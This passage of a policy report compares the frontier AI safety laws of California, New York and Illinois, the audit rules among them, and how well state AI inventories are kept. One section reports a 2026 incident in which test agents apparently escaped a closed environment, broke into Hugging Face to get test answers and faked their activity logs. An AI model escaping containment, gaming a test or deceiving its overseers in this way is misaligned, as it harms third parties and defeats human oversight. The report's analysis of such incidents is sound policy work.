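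In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning behind this design. AI companies have much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to develop their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that this checking is missing, since the attorney general would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares all three states' laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. These views are compatible. SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding, but the company chooses the promises, and often only its employees can tell whether it kept them.

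### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The act's text was closer to that of SB 1047 and included the yearly outside audit and the 72-hour deadline. Its maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the computing cost above which the act treated a model as frontier, so the drafters may have converted SB 1047's percentages into fixed sums. The act also barred any large developer from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

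Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* compares the two texts. The rewrite replaced New York's main definitions with California's:

| | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026, and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Critical harm": at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
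| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model | More than 10^26 operations, including any later training |
| Large developer | Spent over $5 million on one model and over $100 million in total | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Without the distillation part of the definition, the law covers a small model trained on a frontier model's outputs only if the small model's own training passes the threshold.

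The revenue test also changes who has to publish a framework. The original act would have treated a startup as a large developer if it had trained a frontier model and spent $300 million on computing, even if it took in only $50 million the previous year. Under the rewrite, that startup doesn't need a framework, but it must still publish a basic transparency report and report safety incidents.

Some of California's wording made New York's law broader. The casualty threshold fell by about half. New York's original act counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions and the developer's conduct was a "substantial factor" in it. California's definition has neither condition and covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to mass harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing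 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. New York also adopted California's transparency reports and quarterly summaries of internal risks.

In exchange, New York gave up the audit requirement and the ban on deployments that pose an unreasonable risk. Its maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The rewrite also removed the section protecting whistleblowers, even though SB 53 has one.

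New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which now starts when a developer has grounds for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and added a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* also describes a new registration system. Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A company that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

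New York's regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and it can write rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". California's agency has no comparable power. The New York office could use its rulemaking power to demand better evidence from developers, though it is unclear whether it could bring back an audit requirement that legislators removed.

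### Why New York converged

Hochul's approval memo is the best evidence of how the change came about. In it, she raised concerns about the act and made her signature conditional on an agreement with lawmakers to amend it, according to Cooley. New York governors can negotiate substantial changes this way when signing a bill. The legislature had passed the stricter text, so it was the governor who forced the rewrite.

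Hochul's reasons are harder to establish. She signed before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so she can't have learned from its results. She could have learned from the politics around it, since Newsom had vetoed a strict bill and then signed a narrower one, which he presented as a blueprint for other states.

Federal pressure is another possible reason New York moved to California's text, because President Trump signed his order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits that order with narrowing or rolling back bills in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but not with stopping the three frontier laws. SB 53 was already a leading target in Washington, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, so moving to California's text would have offered New York little protection.

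The changes are consistent with an attempt to make compliance cheaper. Most of what New York copied determines which companies and models the law covers and which documents developers must publish, so a developer can prepare one set of documents for both states. But this motive can't explain all the changes. Deleting the whistleblower section made the two laws less alike, and lower fines save money only for companies that break the law.

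Company statements are consistent with this, but they came later. OpenAI had opposed similar bills before it endorsed Illinois's, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. OpenAI called the result "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a national standard in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to write the three states' laws into federal law and then preempt the states. This suggests that at least one large developer prefers a common template to separate laws, but it doesn't show that any company persuaded Hochul to adopt one.

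### What Illinois took from each state

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the "same core regulatory template" as California's and New York's laws. The Act's wording is distinctive enough to show which parts came from which state.

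| Part of the Illinois act | Likely source | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | California | Developers describe how they "approach" ten subjects; New York has "handle" |
| Voluntary disclosures | California | Encourages companies to exceed the minimum; New York left this out |
| Whistleblowers | California | Anonymous internal channel with monthly updates; New York has no such section |
| Incident reports | New York | 72 hours from a "reasonable belief" |
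| Registration | New York | Same ownership thresholds and the same $1,000 daily fine |
| Maximum fines | New York | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois also seems to have copied a mistake from New York. Its act fines anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering. The act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model". Gluck's summary of New York's penalty clause contains the same undefined term.

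The act also contains a mistaken cross-reference, probably left over from an earlier draft. It exempts whistleblowers' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but its whistleblower protections are in Section 20, and Section 30 doesn't deal with reports. Someone could therefore argue that the exemption, which is meant to keep such reports confidential, doesn't cover a report from an employee.

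An earlier Illinois bill followed California even more closely. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced in February, had the same title as the final act. It also proposed "ILCompute", a public cloud computing project, much as SB 53 had called for a public computing cluster in California. The final act contains no such project.

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate president filed SB 315, the bill that passed, in January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed SB 53. But its official title was only "Business-Tech", and it made no progress for a year after April 2025. The AI text almost certainly came from four amendments that Edly-Allen filed in May 2026. The Senate passed the amended bill 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 six days later.

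OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. That support and bipartisan sponsorship may explain why the bill passed so quickly even though it has a stricter rule than either of the laws it was modeled on.

### How the Illinois audit works

The stricter rule is the yearly outside audit, and its wording resembles the clause that New York had deleted two months earlier. According to Cooley, the original RAISE Act required large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit of compliance, and Illinois's act uses the same five words and structure. The idea may still have come from Illinois, even if the final wording came from New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025), by Representative Daniel Didech, would have required a yearly report from "a reputable third-party auditor", and Didech later became SB 315's main House sponsor.

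The audit works in five steps:

1. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor needs experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.
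3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The report must also cover the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.
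5. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The audit covers Section 10 of the act, which contains the duties to publish a framework, comply with it, publish transparency reports and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't directly cover incident reporting or the treatment of whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

The act requires a company to describe its danger thresholds but doesn't set any, so an auditor can catch a company breaking its own commitments but has little basis for objecting to weak ones. If a developer commits in its framework to test whether each model could help with biological weapons before release, and then skips the test, the auditor should report a deviation, and the attorney general can seek a fine. But if the developer sets the threshold so high that no model will ever reach it, it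 can pass the audit.

State officials may also see less than the auditor does. They can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact their copy too, for reasons that include protecting trade secrets and security. However, another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so the act's drafters seem to have expected officials to receive some. The developer must hire an auditor every year, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

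### Scoring the duties

The table uses the four-part test for an operative requirement and scores each duty as it applies to a large developer.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or protocol | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 (from 2028) |
| Publish a report with each new model | 4 | None | 4 | 4 |
| Send the state summaries of internal risks | 4 | None | 4 | 4 |
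| Report critical safety incidents | 4 (15 days) | 4 (72 hours) | 4 (72 hours) | 4 (72 hours) |
| Get a yearly outside audit | None | 4 | None | 4 (from 2028) |
| Avoid deployments that pose unreasonable risk | None | 3 | None | None |
| Protect whistleblowers | 4 | 4 | None | 4 |
| Register with the state | None | None | 4 | 4 |

These scores are much higher than those for executive orders or school guidance, and many of them result from copying, which can spread enforceable duties from one state to another. New York's law did not require a transparency report until the state copied California's requirement, and Illinois copied New York's registration duty along with its penalty.

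New York's case also shows that adopting a template can weaken a law. The rewrite increased the number of duties with the top score of four from four to five, but the new ones require a company to file or publish something about itself. The audit that the rewrite removed would have had an outsider check whether what the company published was true. The rewrite also removed the deployment ban, the only rule in any of the four texts that could have made a company hold back a dangerous model, though it scored only three because "unreasonable risk" is hard to measure. Counting operative requirements would not show what was lost with the audit and the ban.

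Copying may be only part of the reason New York's act was weakened. Hochul had concerns about the original act and might have weakened it even if SB 53 had never existed. California's law gave her a finished text that had no audit or deployment ban and that another governor had already signed. Using the same template didn't weaken Illinois's law, because legislators there added an audit.

The table leaves out a company's duty to follow its own framework because the score depends on what the company writes in the framework. The duty scores four if the company promises a specific test before each release, and three if it promises only to "consider" the risks.

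California and Illinois both require smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but their fines apply only to large developers. A small company that conceals an incident would be breaking the law even though neither law's text sets a penalty for it, so the duty scores three for such a company.

All three laws let a developer satisfy certain state duties by following equivalent federal rules, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. Illinois borrowed this clause but added a condition to protect its audit requirement. A federal rule qualifies there only if it also requires outside audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's.

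### California's auditing laws

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026, two months after Pritzker signed Illinois's. Neither California law requires frontier developers to be audited. SB 813 sets up a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent verification organizations, in the words of Senator McNerney's office, speaking for the bill's sponsor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls these organizations "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. AB 1405 requires the state to create a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

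California regulates auditors without requiring audits. Illinois requires audits, but its act lets developers choose any auditor that meets formal conditions for competence and independence. The act does not require state approval of that choice or let the state reject a lenient auditor in advance.

The Center for American Entrepreneurship argued in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (June 2026) that no infrastructure existed anywhere to credibly carry out audits like those Illinois requires. California's laws start to build that infrastructure, but the state's registry may open a year after the Illinois audits begin. It is also unclear whether a California firm auditing a developer for Illinois would need to register, because that depends on whether "state law" includes another state's law.

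Virginia has taken a smaller step with HB 797, which directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois and California measures, presents the three states' laws as parts of one emerging system. That may prove right, since a state could combine Illinois's mandate with California's registry, though none has done so yet.

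Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both California bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. The alliance warned that separate California standards would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. A single set of audit methods for every state would avoid much of that problem, but someone would need to write those methods first.

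### Bills that did not become law

The three laws belong to a larger group of similar bills, not all of which were enacted. In July 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Michigan's AI Transparency Act as the most significant bills to follow SB 1047. All three would have required major developers to publish "Safety and Security Protocols". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* places a Michigan bill, HB 4668, and a Massachusetts Senate bill in the same family as the three laws. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute still counted only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted such a law.

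Illinois's own legislature produced several versions that it didn't enact. Besides HB3506 and SB3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* would have combined third-party audits of large frontier developers with rules on child safety for chatbot companies. That gives nine bills in all:

| State | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047, SB 53 | SB 53 |
| New York | RAISE Act | RAISE Act, then rewritten |
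| Illinois | HB3506, SB3312, HB4705, SB 315 | SB 315 |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | None by October 2026 |
| Massachusetts | One Senate bill | None by October 2026 |

Three of the nine bills became law, which is a high rate for AI legislation, but the list is incomplete and some of the Illinois bills were alternatives to one another. Three of the five states passed a law. The Michigan and Massachusetts bills show that the template doesn't pass everywhere it is introduced, which a legislator who sees only the three laws might miss.

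California, New York and Illinois also have similarities unrelated to the text of their laws. They are the only three states that fit both of the combinations Denford and colleagues associated with many AI bills, and all three have Democratic governors. Each might have regulated frontier AI without the others' example, though not in the same words. The template's appeal to Republicans is less certain. Every Illinois House member who voted on SB 315, including the Republicans, supported it, but no Republican governor has signed a law of this kind.

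Michigan's bill, as Carnegie described it in 2025, used the older "safety and security protocol" that California and New York have since abandoned. Its sponsors could still switch to the common template, but they would then have to choose between the versions with and without an audit.

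## Whether copied duties are carried out

A clause that names an actor, a deadline and a penalty can still be ignored. In the classic explanation, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt offices, policies and procedures because others expect a respectable organization to have them, whether or not they help with the work. Adopting them brings immediate legitimacy, but following them may be expensive or disruptive. Organizations therefore keep their formal rules separate from their daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Organizations maintain this gap by leaving goals vague, avoiding close inspection and assuming that everyone acts in good faith. A school, for example, can show that all its teachers are certified without anyone ever watching a lesson.

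Decoupling is easy in AI policy. A governor gets credit for a policy on the day it is announced, and few voters will ever find out whether the motor vehicle department followed it. Copying makes decoupling easier because a state can borrow a policy's wording without hiring the staff to check compliance. But an agency may also neglect a rule simply because it hasn't heard of it, lacks the people to follow it, or thinks it doesn't apply. Decoupling is the better explanation where the officials who adopted a rule left nobody to check it.

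### California's empty inventory

Inventories are a good place to look for gaps between policy and practice, because anyone who knows of a missing system can show that the list is incomplete. A 2023 California law, AB 302, requires a yearly inventory of the state's "high-risk" automated decision systems. These systems assist or replace human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those on jobs, health care or criminal justice.

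The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) describes the first attempt. The department emailed instructions to 204 agencies and sent weekly reminders. Of those agencies, 198 answered, and none reported a high-risk system. The 198 included the corrections department and the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits. Yet corrections staff had used a scoring tool called COMPAS on prisoners for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The employment department's fraud detection system paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020.

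The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use, one in development and one that the state university system had tried and dropped. This time the department interviewed agencies about their entries, asking whether anyone used the feature, whom it affected and how its output fed into a decision. CalMatters reports that the department credits this closer checking for the higher count.

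The interviews can't be the whole explanation, because the department describes interviewing only agencies that had already reported a system. This check was better at removing doubtful entries than at finding missing ones. Six agencies withdrew their entries, including the finance department, which uses AI to analyze bills. The corrections department had to report its three systems before anyone could interview it about them. Clearer instructions or press coverage of the previous year's count of zero may have prompted it to do so.

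The definition also remains unclear. For example, the department notes that the law's six listed areas don't cover tax systems. But the law introduces those areas with the word "including", so the list may not be exhaustive, and the inventory contains a tool for checking cannabis packaging, which doesn't clearly fit any of them. Each agency still decides for itself whether a system counts.

Even so, the second inventory gives the public information that the first did not. One of the corrections department's tools predicts the risk of a new felony arrest on a scale from 1 to 5. A prisoner who scores 5 can't join the state's community reentry programs. The department can't change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

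### New York's audit and inventory

In April 2025, New York's comptroller published an audit of AI governance at four state agencies, covering January 2019 to November 2024. According to GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, auditors found that the state's eight-page AI policy gave little detailed guidance, referred agencies to federal policies for more, and had two sentences on managing bias. None of the four agencies had regularly reviewed its AI for accuracy or bias, and the state had no inventory of the AI it used.

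The agencies had fallen short for different reasons. The Office for the Aging, which gives companion robots to lonely older people, told the auditors that it had not known about the state's policy at first. The Department of Motor Vehicles argued that its facial recognition software was not AI under the policy, although the state's technology office had decided that it was. The department also defended its testing of a separate system for checking documents. The corrections department's contract for software that monitors prisoners' phone calls did nothing to address bias, and the department accepted the auditors' recommendations. Only some of this looks like decoupling by the agencies. The technology office fits the theory better, since it had issued a policy without finding out who was using AI.

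New York published its first AI inventory on December 30, 2025. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies listed any programs, and they listed 19 in all, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026).

| | California, first | California, second | New York, first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2025 | June 2026 | December 2025 |
| What counts | High-risk automated decision systems | The same | AI that directly affects the public |
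| Agencies listing a system | 0 of 204 | 4 of 182 | 13 of about 100 |
| Systems listed | 0 | 8, of which 6 in use | 19 |
| Checking | Reminders to reply | Interviews about reported systems | No independent validation |

New York's AI inventory has obvious omissions. The motor vehicle department listed two AI tools but not the facial recognition software it has used since 2010. The homeland security agency listed Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but the State Police, which also uses it, doesn't appear at all. The inventory also omits chatbots at at least seven county social services departments. Some omissions may be legitimate, because a 2024 law lets the state withhold details from the public version. The head of the technology office told legislators that the list was probably "smaller than it should be" but didn't know whether the law was the reason.

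New York defines AI much as Mississippi and Congress do, so a state that borrows the federal definition may not avoid New York's problem. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that agencies could reasonably disagree about whether software that ranks permit applications, for example, directly affects the public. She thinks federal agencies do better because they must ask whether a system could harm people's rights, health or safety, and their answers go through several stages of review.

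New York revised its policy twice after the audit, in March 2025 and June 2026. The second revision narrowed the reporting duty from "state entities" to "state agencies". It also dropped a provision that would have made some agencies, including the Labor Department, assess risks jointly with the technology office. The Labor Department uses software from Eightfold, which faces a lawsuit over its screening practices, to match job seekers with openings. A spokesperson for the technology office said it had given agencies more training and documentation for the next round, which is due at the end of December 2026.

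Cities can also be slow to follow through. The comptroller audited New York City's AI governance in 2023 and later checked whether the city had acted on the recommendations. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only "partially implemented" each of the three recommendations and still lacked requirements for approving AI tools.

In both states, people outside the agencies already knew about the missing systems. New York has a comptroller who audits AI, and reporters in both states compared the lists with contracts and earlier coverage. A smaller state with a similar inventory rule might publish an equally incomplete list without anyone noticing. The legislatures with the fewest staff copy the most, so copied duties may tend to end up in the states with the least scrutiny, though nobody seems to have tested this.

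### Training and access

*State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026) cites figures from an association of state technology chiefs showing that, by late 2024, employees in 82% of state technology offices were using generative AI every day. In a separate survey by Pew, only 24% of states had rules for the data involved. The gap is wide, though the surveys asked about different things.

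Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2025) rated the 50 states and Washington, D.C. on their readiness for AI. Twenty-eight of the 51 reached one of the top two levels on leadership and governance, but only 14 did on training and skills. This is roughly what Meyer and Rowan would predict, since appointing an AI officer is quicker than teaching thousands of employees. However, the ratings rest mostly on published orders, laws and policies, so a state could score well without carrying out much of what it has published.

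Figures on completed training are harder to find than announcements of training. New Jersey had trained more than 9,000 employees by mid-2025, according to Code for America, and Sofi counts more than 15,000 users of the state's AI assistant by 2026. Because the dates differ, these figures don't show how many people used the assistant without training.

Pennsylvania has a simpler way to get compliance, because employees can't log in to the state's version of ChatGPT until they finish a course. Colorado required training and a signed attestation before it gave employees access to Google's Gemini. Another state could copy this kind of rule without hiring inspectors, because withholding access partly enforces it. However, finishing a course doesn't show that employees check what the chatbot writes.

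In April 2026, a year after the comptroller's audit, New York announced that it would expand its own assistant, AI Pro, from 1,200 employees to more than 100,000. The state's standard contract terms bar AI vendors from training on its data and let the state demand independent audits. But Sofi found nothing in the public announcements to show whether those terms apply to Google, which supplies the underlying model.

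### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so California has the longest record of the three states with frontier laws. The law's requirement to publish a safety framework may have changed developers' behavior less than its requirement to follow one. The major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, according to the state's introduction to the law on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES receives the reports that SB 53 requires.

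Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by ignoring its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, February 2026). The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that level of risk and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it. To settle the matter, someone would have to interpret OpenAI's own framework and examine what the company did before the release.

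A harder case for the reporting duty came in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own test of hacking skills. Agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a closed environment through an unknown software flaw and tried to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

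At a legislative hearing on August 10, a Cal OES official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of them require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth covers deception by a model, but only if three conditions hold at once:

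| Condition | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents faked parts of their activity logs | They may simply have used every means of solving the task |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | The test was not meant to produce an attack on a real company | It happened during an evaluation |
| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Models broke into another company without instructions to do so | No injuries and limited financial damage |

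In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the answer was unclear, and noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided the evidence about the faked logs in late August, after the official had given the state's view. That evidence strengthens the case for deception but does little to show that the third condition was met, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

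The law leaves the state dependent on voluntary disclosure. METR and Redwood Research, two safety research groups, could investigate only because OpenAI let them. OpenAI limited them to June 26 through July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so they copied the gap in the definition along with the reporting duty. Illinois's governor signed that state's act ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the state could not have taken it into account. All three reporting duties score four on the test for an operative requirement, but the test does not measure how rarely a duty applies. New York's regulator may be able to widen that state's definition by writing rules. In California, Cal OES can adopt regulations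 that accept equivalent federal reporting rules, according to the statute's text on CounselStack, but the legislature would have to widen the definition.

The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use have a similar weakness. They cover only the assessments a developer makes, and the developer may replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report on their assessments without setting a minimum standard for them gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

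Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53 (McGuireWoods, 2025), and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, a case under SB 53 would need another violation, such as a broken promise in the company's framework. The law's supporters can't yet point to a penalty that changed a company's behavior. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

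State officials have since accepted that the law needs work. On September 18, Governor Newsom signed an executive order that, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), revives parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists mandatory outside verification and wider incident reporting among the subjects he ordered agencies to study. The resulting recommendations, announced on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), support both measures but don't change any company's duties until the state acts on them.

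### Who would do the checking

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve others treat these first years as the time when California decides what SB 53 means in practice, and they identify three choices the statute leaves open.

The state still has to choose which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Vague promises are harder to enforce than specific ones, so without guidance from the state the law may reward vagueness. Cal OES's portal accepts incident reports from the public as well as from developers, so officials have to distinguish a serious loss of control from a chatbot's rude answer. According to Arnold and Llerena, the law requires little more from a developer than a date and a short description, which makes the sorting harder.

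Cal OES has given this work to its cybersecurity center. Experience with network break-ins would help with an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but probably less with judging whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The center's page on the law doesn't include the number of reports received or the number of people who read them. Cal OES has hired at least one person who knows the subject, a writer of the Carnegie report. Another writer has gone to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI, which suggests states will have to compete hard for such people.

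A state that copies SB 53 gets the law's duties but not California's staff. It could rely on California's office for some purposes. Frameworks and model reports are public, so an official in Michigan can read them as easily as an official in Sacramento, and a finding by California's attorney general would be useful in every state.

Starting in 2027, Cal OES will publish yearly summaries of incidents, but these will be anonymized and combined, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Arnold and Llerena write that some state laws also restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal use, and they argue that this information is most valuable to federal agencies with national security expertise. A regulator in another state might therefore learn that California received several reports of deceptive models without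 learning which company sent them. New York makes large developers pay a share of its regulator's costs, which gives the office a source of money for hiring its own experts.

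## What state copying can do for the governance of frontier AI

A frontier developer trains a model once and sells it across the country, so one state's law can affect people in all the others. Kohler uses the term "technology federalism" for the broader pattern in which states, acting alone or through networks of officials, regulate new technologies first because Congress is slow to act. State rules can reach the whole industry if companies follow a large state's rule everywhere, if several states pass matching laws that a company can satisfy with one set of documents, or if Congress adopts the states' text.

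### Three routes to a national rule

California has long set standards that spread beyond its borders, including on the environment and consumer protection. Kohler cites this "California Effect" as one reason why a single state featured so heavily in the global debate on AI safety. The effect occurs only if leaving the state would cost a company more than complying, and making a special version for the state would cost more than following the rule everywhere. Frontier AI mostly meets both conditions. California is the center of the industry, so leaving would be expensive, and a test of whether a model helps people build weapons covers the same model that people use in other states. A rule about notices to users is different, because a website can show a notice only in the states that require it.

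There is little evidence so far that California has changed what developers do. The major developers already published safety frameworks before SB 53, and no known case has ended in a penalty for breaking one. Companies that sell in Europe also face EU rules whose strictest tier starts at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS finds that those rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law, so large developers probably already do most of what some Californian duties require.

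CSIS doubts that any one government exported its rules to the others, because the same people worked on several texts at once. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice chair of another group on that code and a coauthor of the report behind SB 53. The same few companies also commented on all of these texts. CSIS calls this overlap coevolution, and it makes a California Effect hard to isolate.

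Matching laws make each additional law cheaper to obey. This requires common definitions and documents, which New York accepted when it rewrote the RAISE Act. Massachusetts's pending bill, S. 2630, also uses California's revenue threshold. Remaining differences, such as reporting deadlines, matter less because a developer can work to the strictest one. A developer that has to describe an incident to New York within 72 hours can send much the same report to California, which allows 15 days.

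Cheaper compliance doesn't make a model safer, but it gives companies less reason to fight the next bill.

Congress could do the most, since a federal law would apply everywhere and could come with federal money. Privacy law is a discouraging precedent. Kohler counted at least nineteen states that had passed comprehensive privacy laws since California's in 2018, but when he wrote in February 2025, Congress still hadn't passed one. Federal legislation on frontier AI has moved faster. Two House members released a draft bill about eight months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and much of its text recognizably follows California's law.

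### How many states are enough?

Few companies are in scope. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the 10^26 threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concludes that in practice SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds cover just those two developers. That is probably an undercount, because Epoch works from outside estimates and its list omits a later OpenAI model that was the subject of the first public complaint under SB 53. Even so, there are far fewer large frontier developers than employers that use hiring software.

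With so few companies, the value of another state's law depends on the kind of duty it contains.

| Duty | What one state achieves | What another state adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or model report | Everyone can read it | Almost nothing, unless it requires different content |
| Report confidentially to officials | One office learns of the problem | A second office, perhaps with better experts |
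| Hire an outside auditor | One audit, with a public summary | Little, unless its standard is higher |
| Pay fines for violations | One attorney general can sue | Another enforcer and a larger total fine |
| Keep a dangerous model off the market | The developer may avoid that state | A bigger share of the market closed to the model |

One state's law is nearly enough for public disclosure. Laws in a second and third state are a backup in case the first state repeals its law or doesn't enforce it. Illinois's law mattered more than a plain copy of SB 53 would have, because it required an audit, which neither California nor New York did.

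Each state that copies the fine adds little relative to a developer's revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in each of the three states, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. If all fifty states copied the fine and each could impose it for the same broken promise, the total would be $50 million. That is 10% of that company's revenue, but 0.25% for a developer with revenue of $20 billion.

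State copying is least necessary for the duties that have already spread, and would help most with one that no state now has, a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. The original RAISE Act included this ban, but New York deleted it. If one small state adopted the ban, a company could respond by not offering the model there, which would hardly change the danger to anyone, including that state's residents. It would be much harder for a company to withdraw a model from California, New York and Illinois together.

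### Objections to governing from the states

Many AI companies want federal preemption so that they don't have to follow a patchwork of state rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trump administration officials add that preemption would help innovation. But the patchwork is small for frontier models. Three states have frontier AI laws, their main definitions match, and a developer can comply with all three by following the strictest version of each duty.

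The complaint has more force against other state laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data and has no size threshold, so it covers startups as well as OpenAI. State laws on chatbots and automated decisions also vary a great deal. Yet the House draft would preempt laws on developing models, where the leading states mostly agree, and preserve laws on using them.

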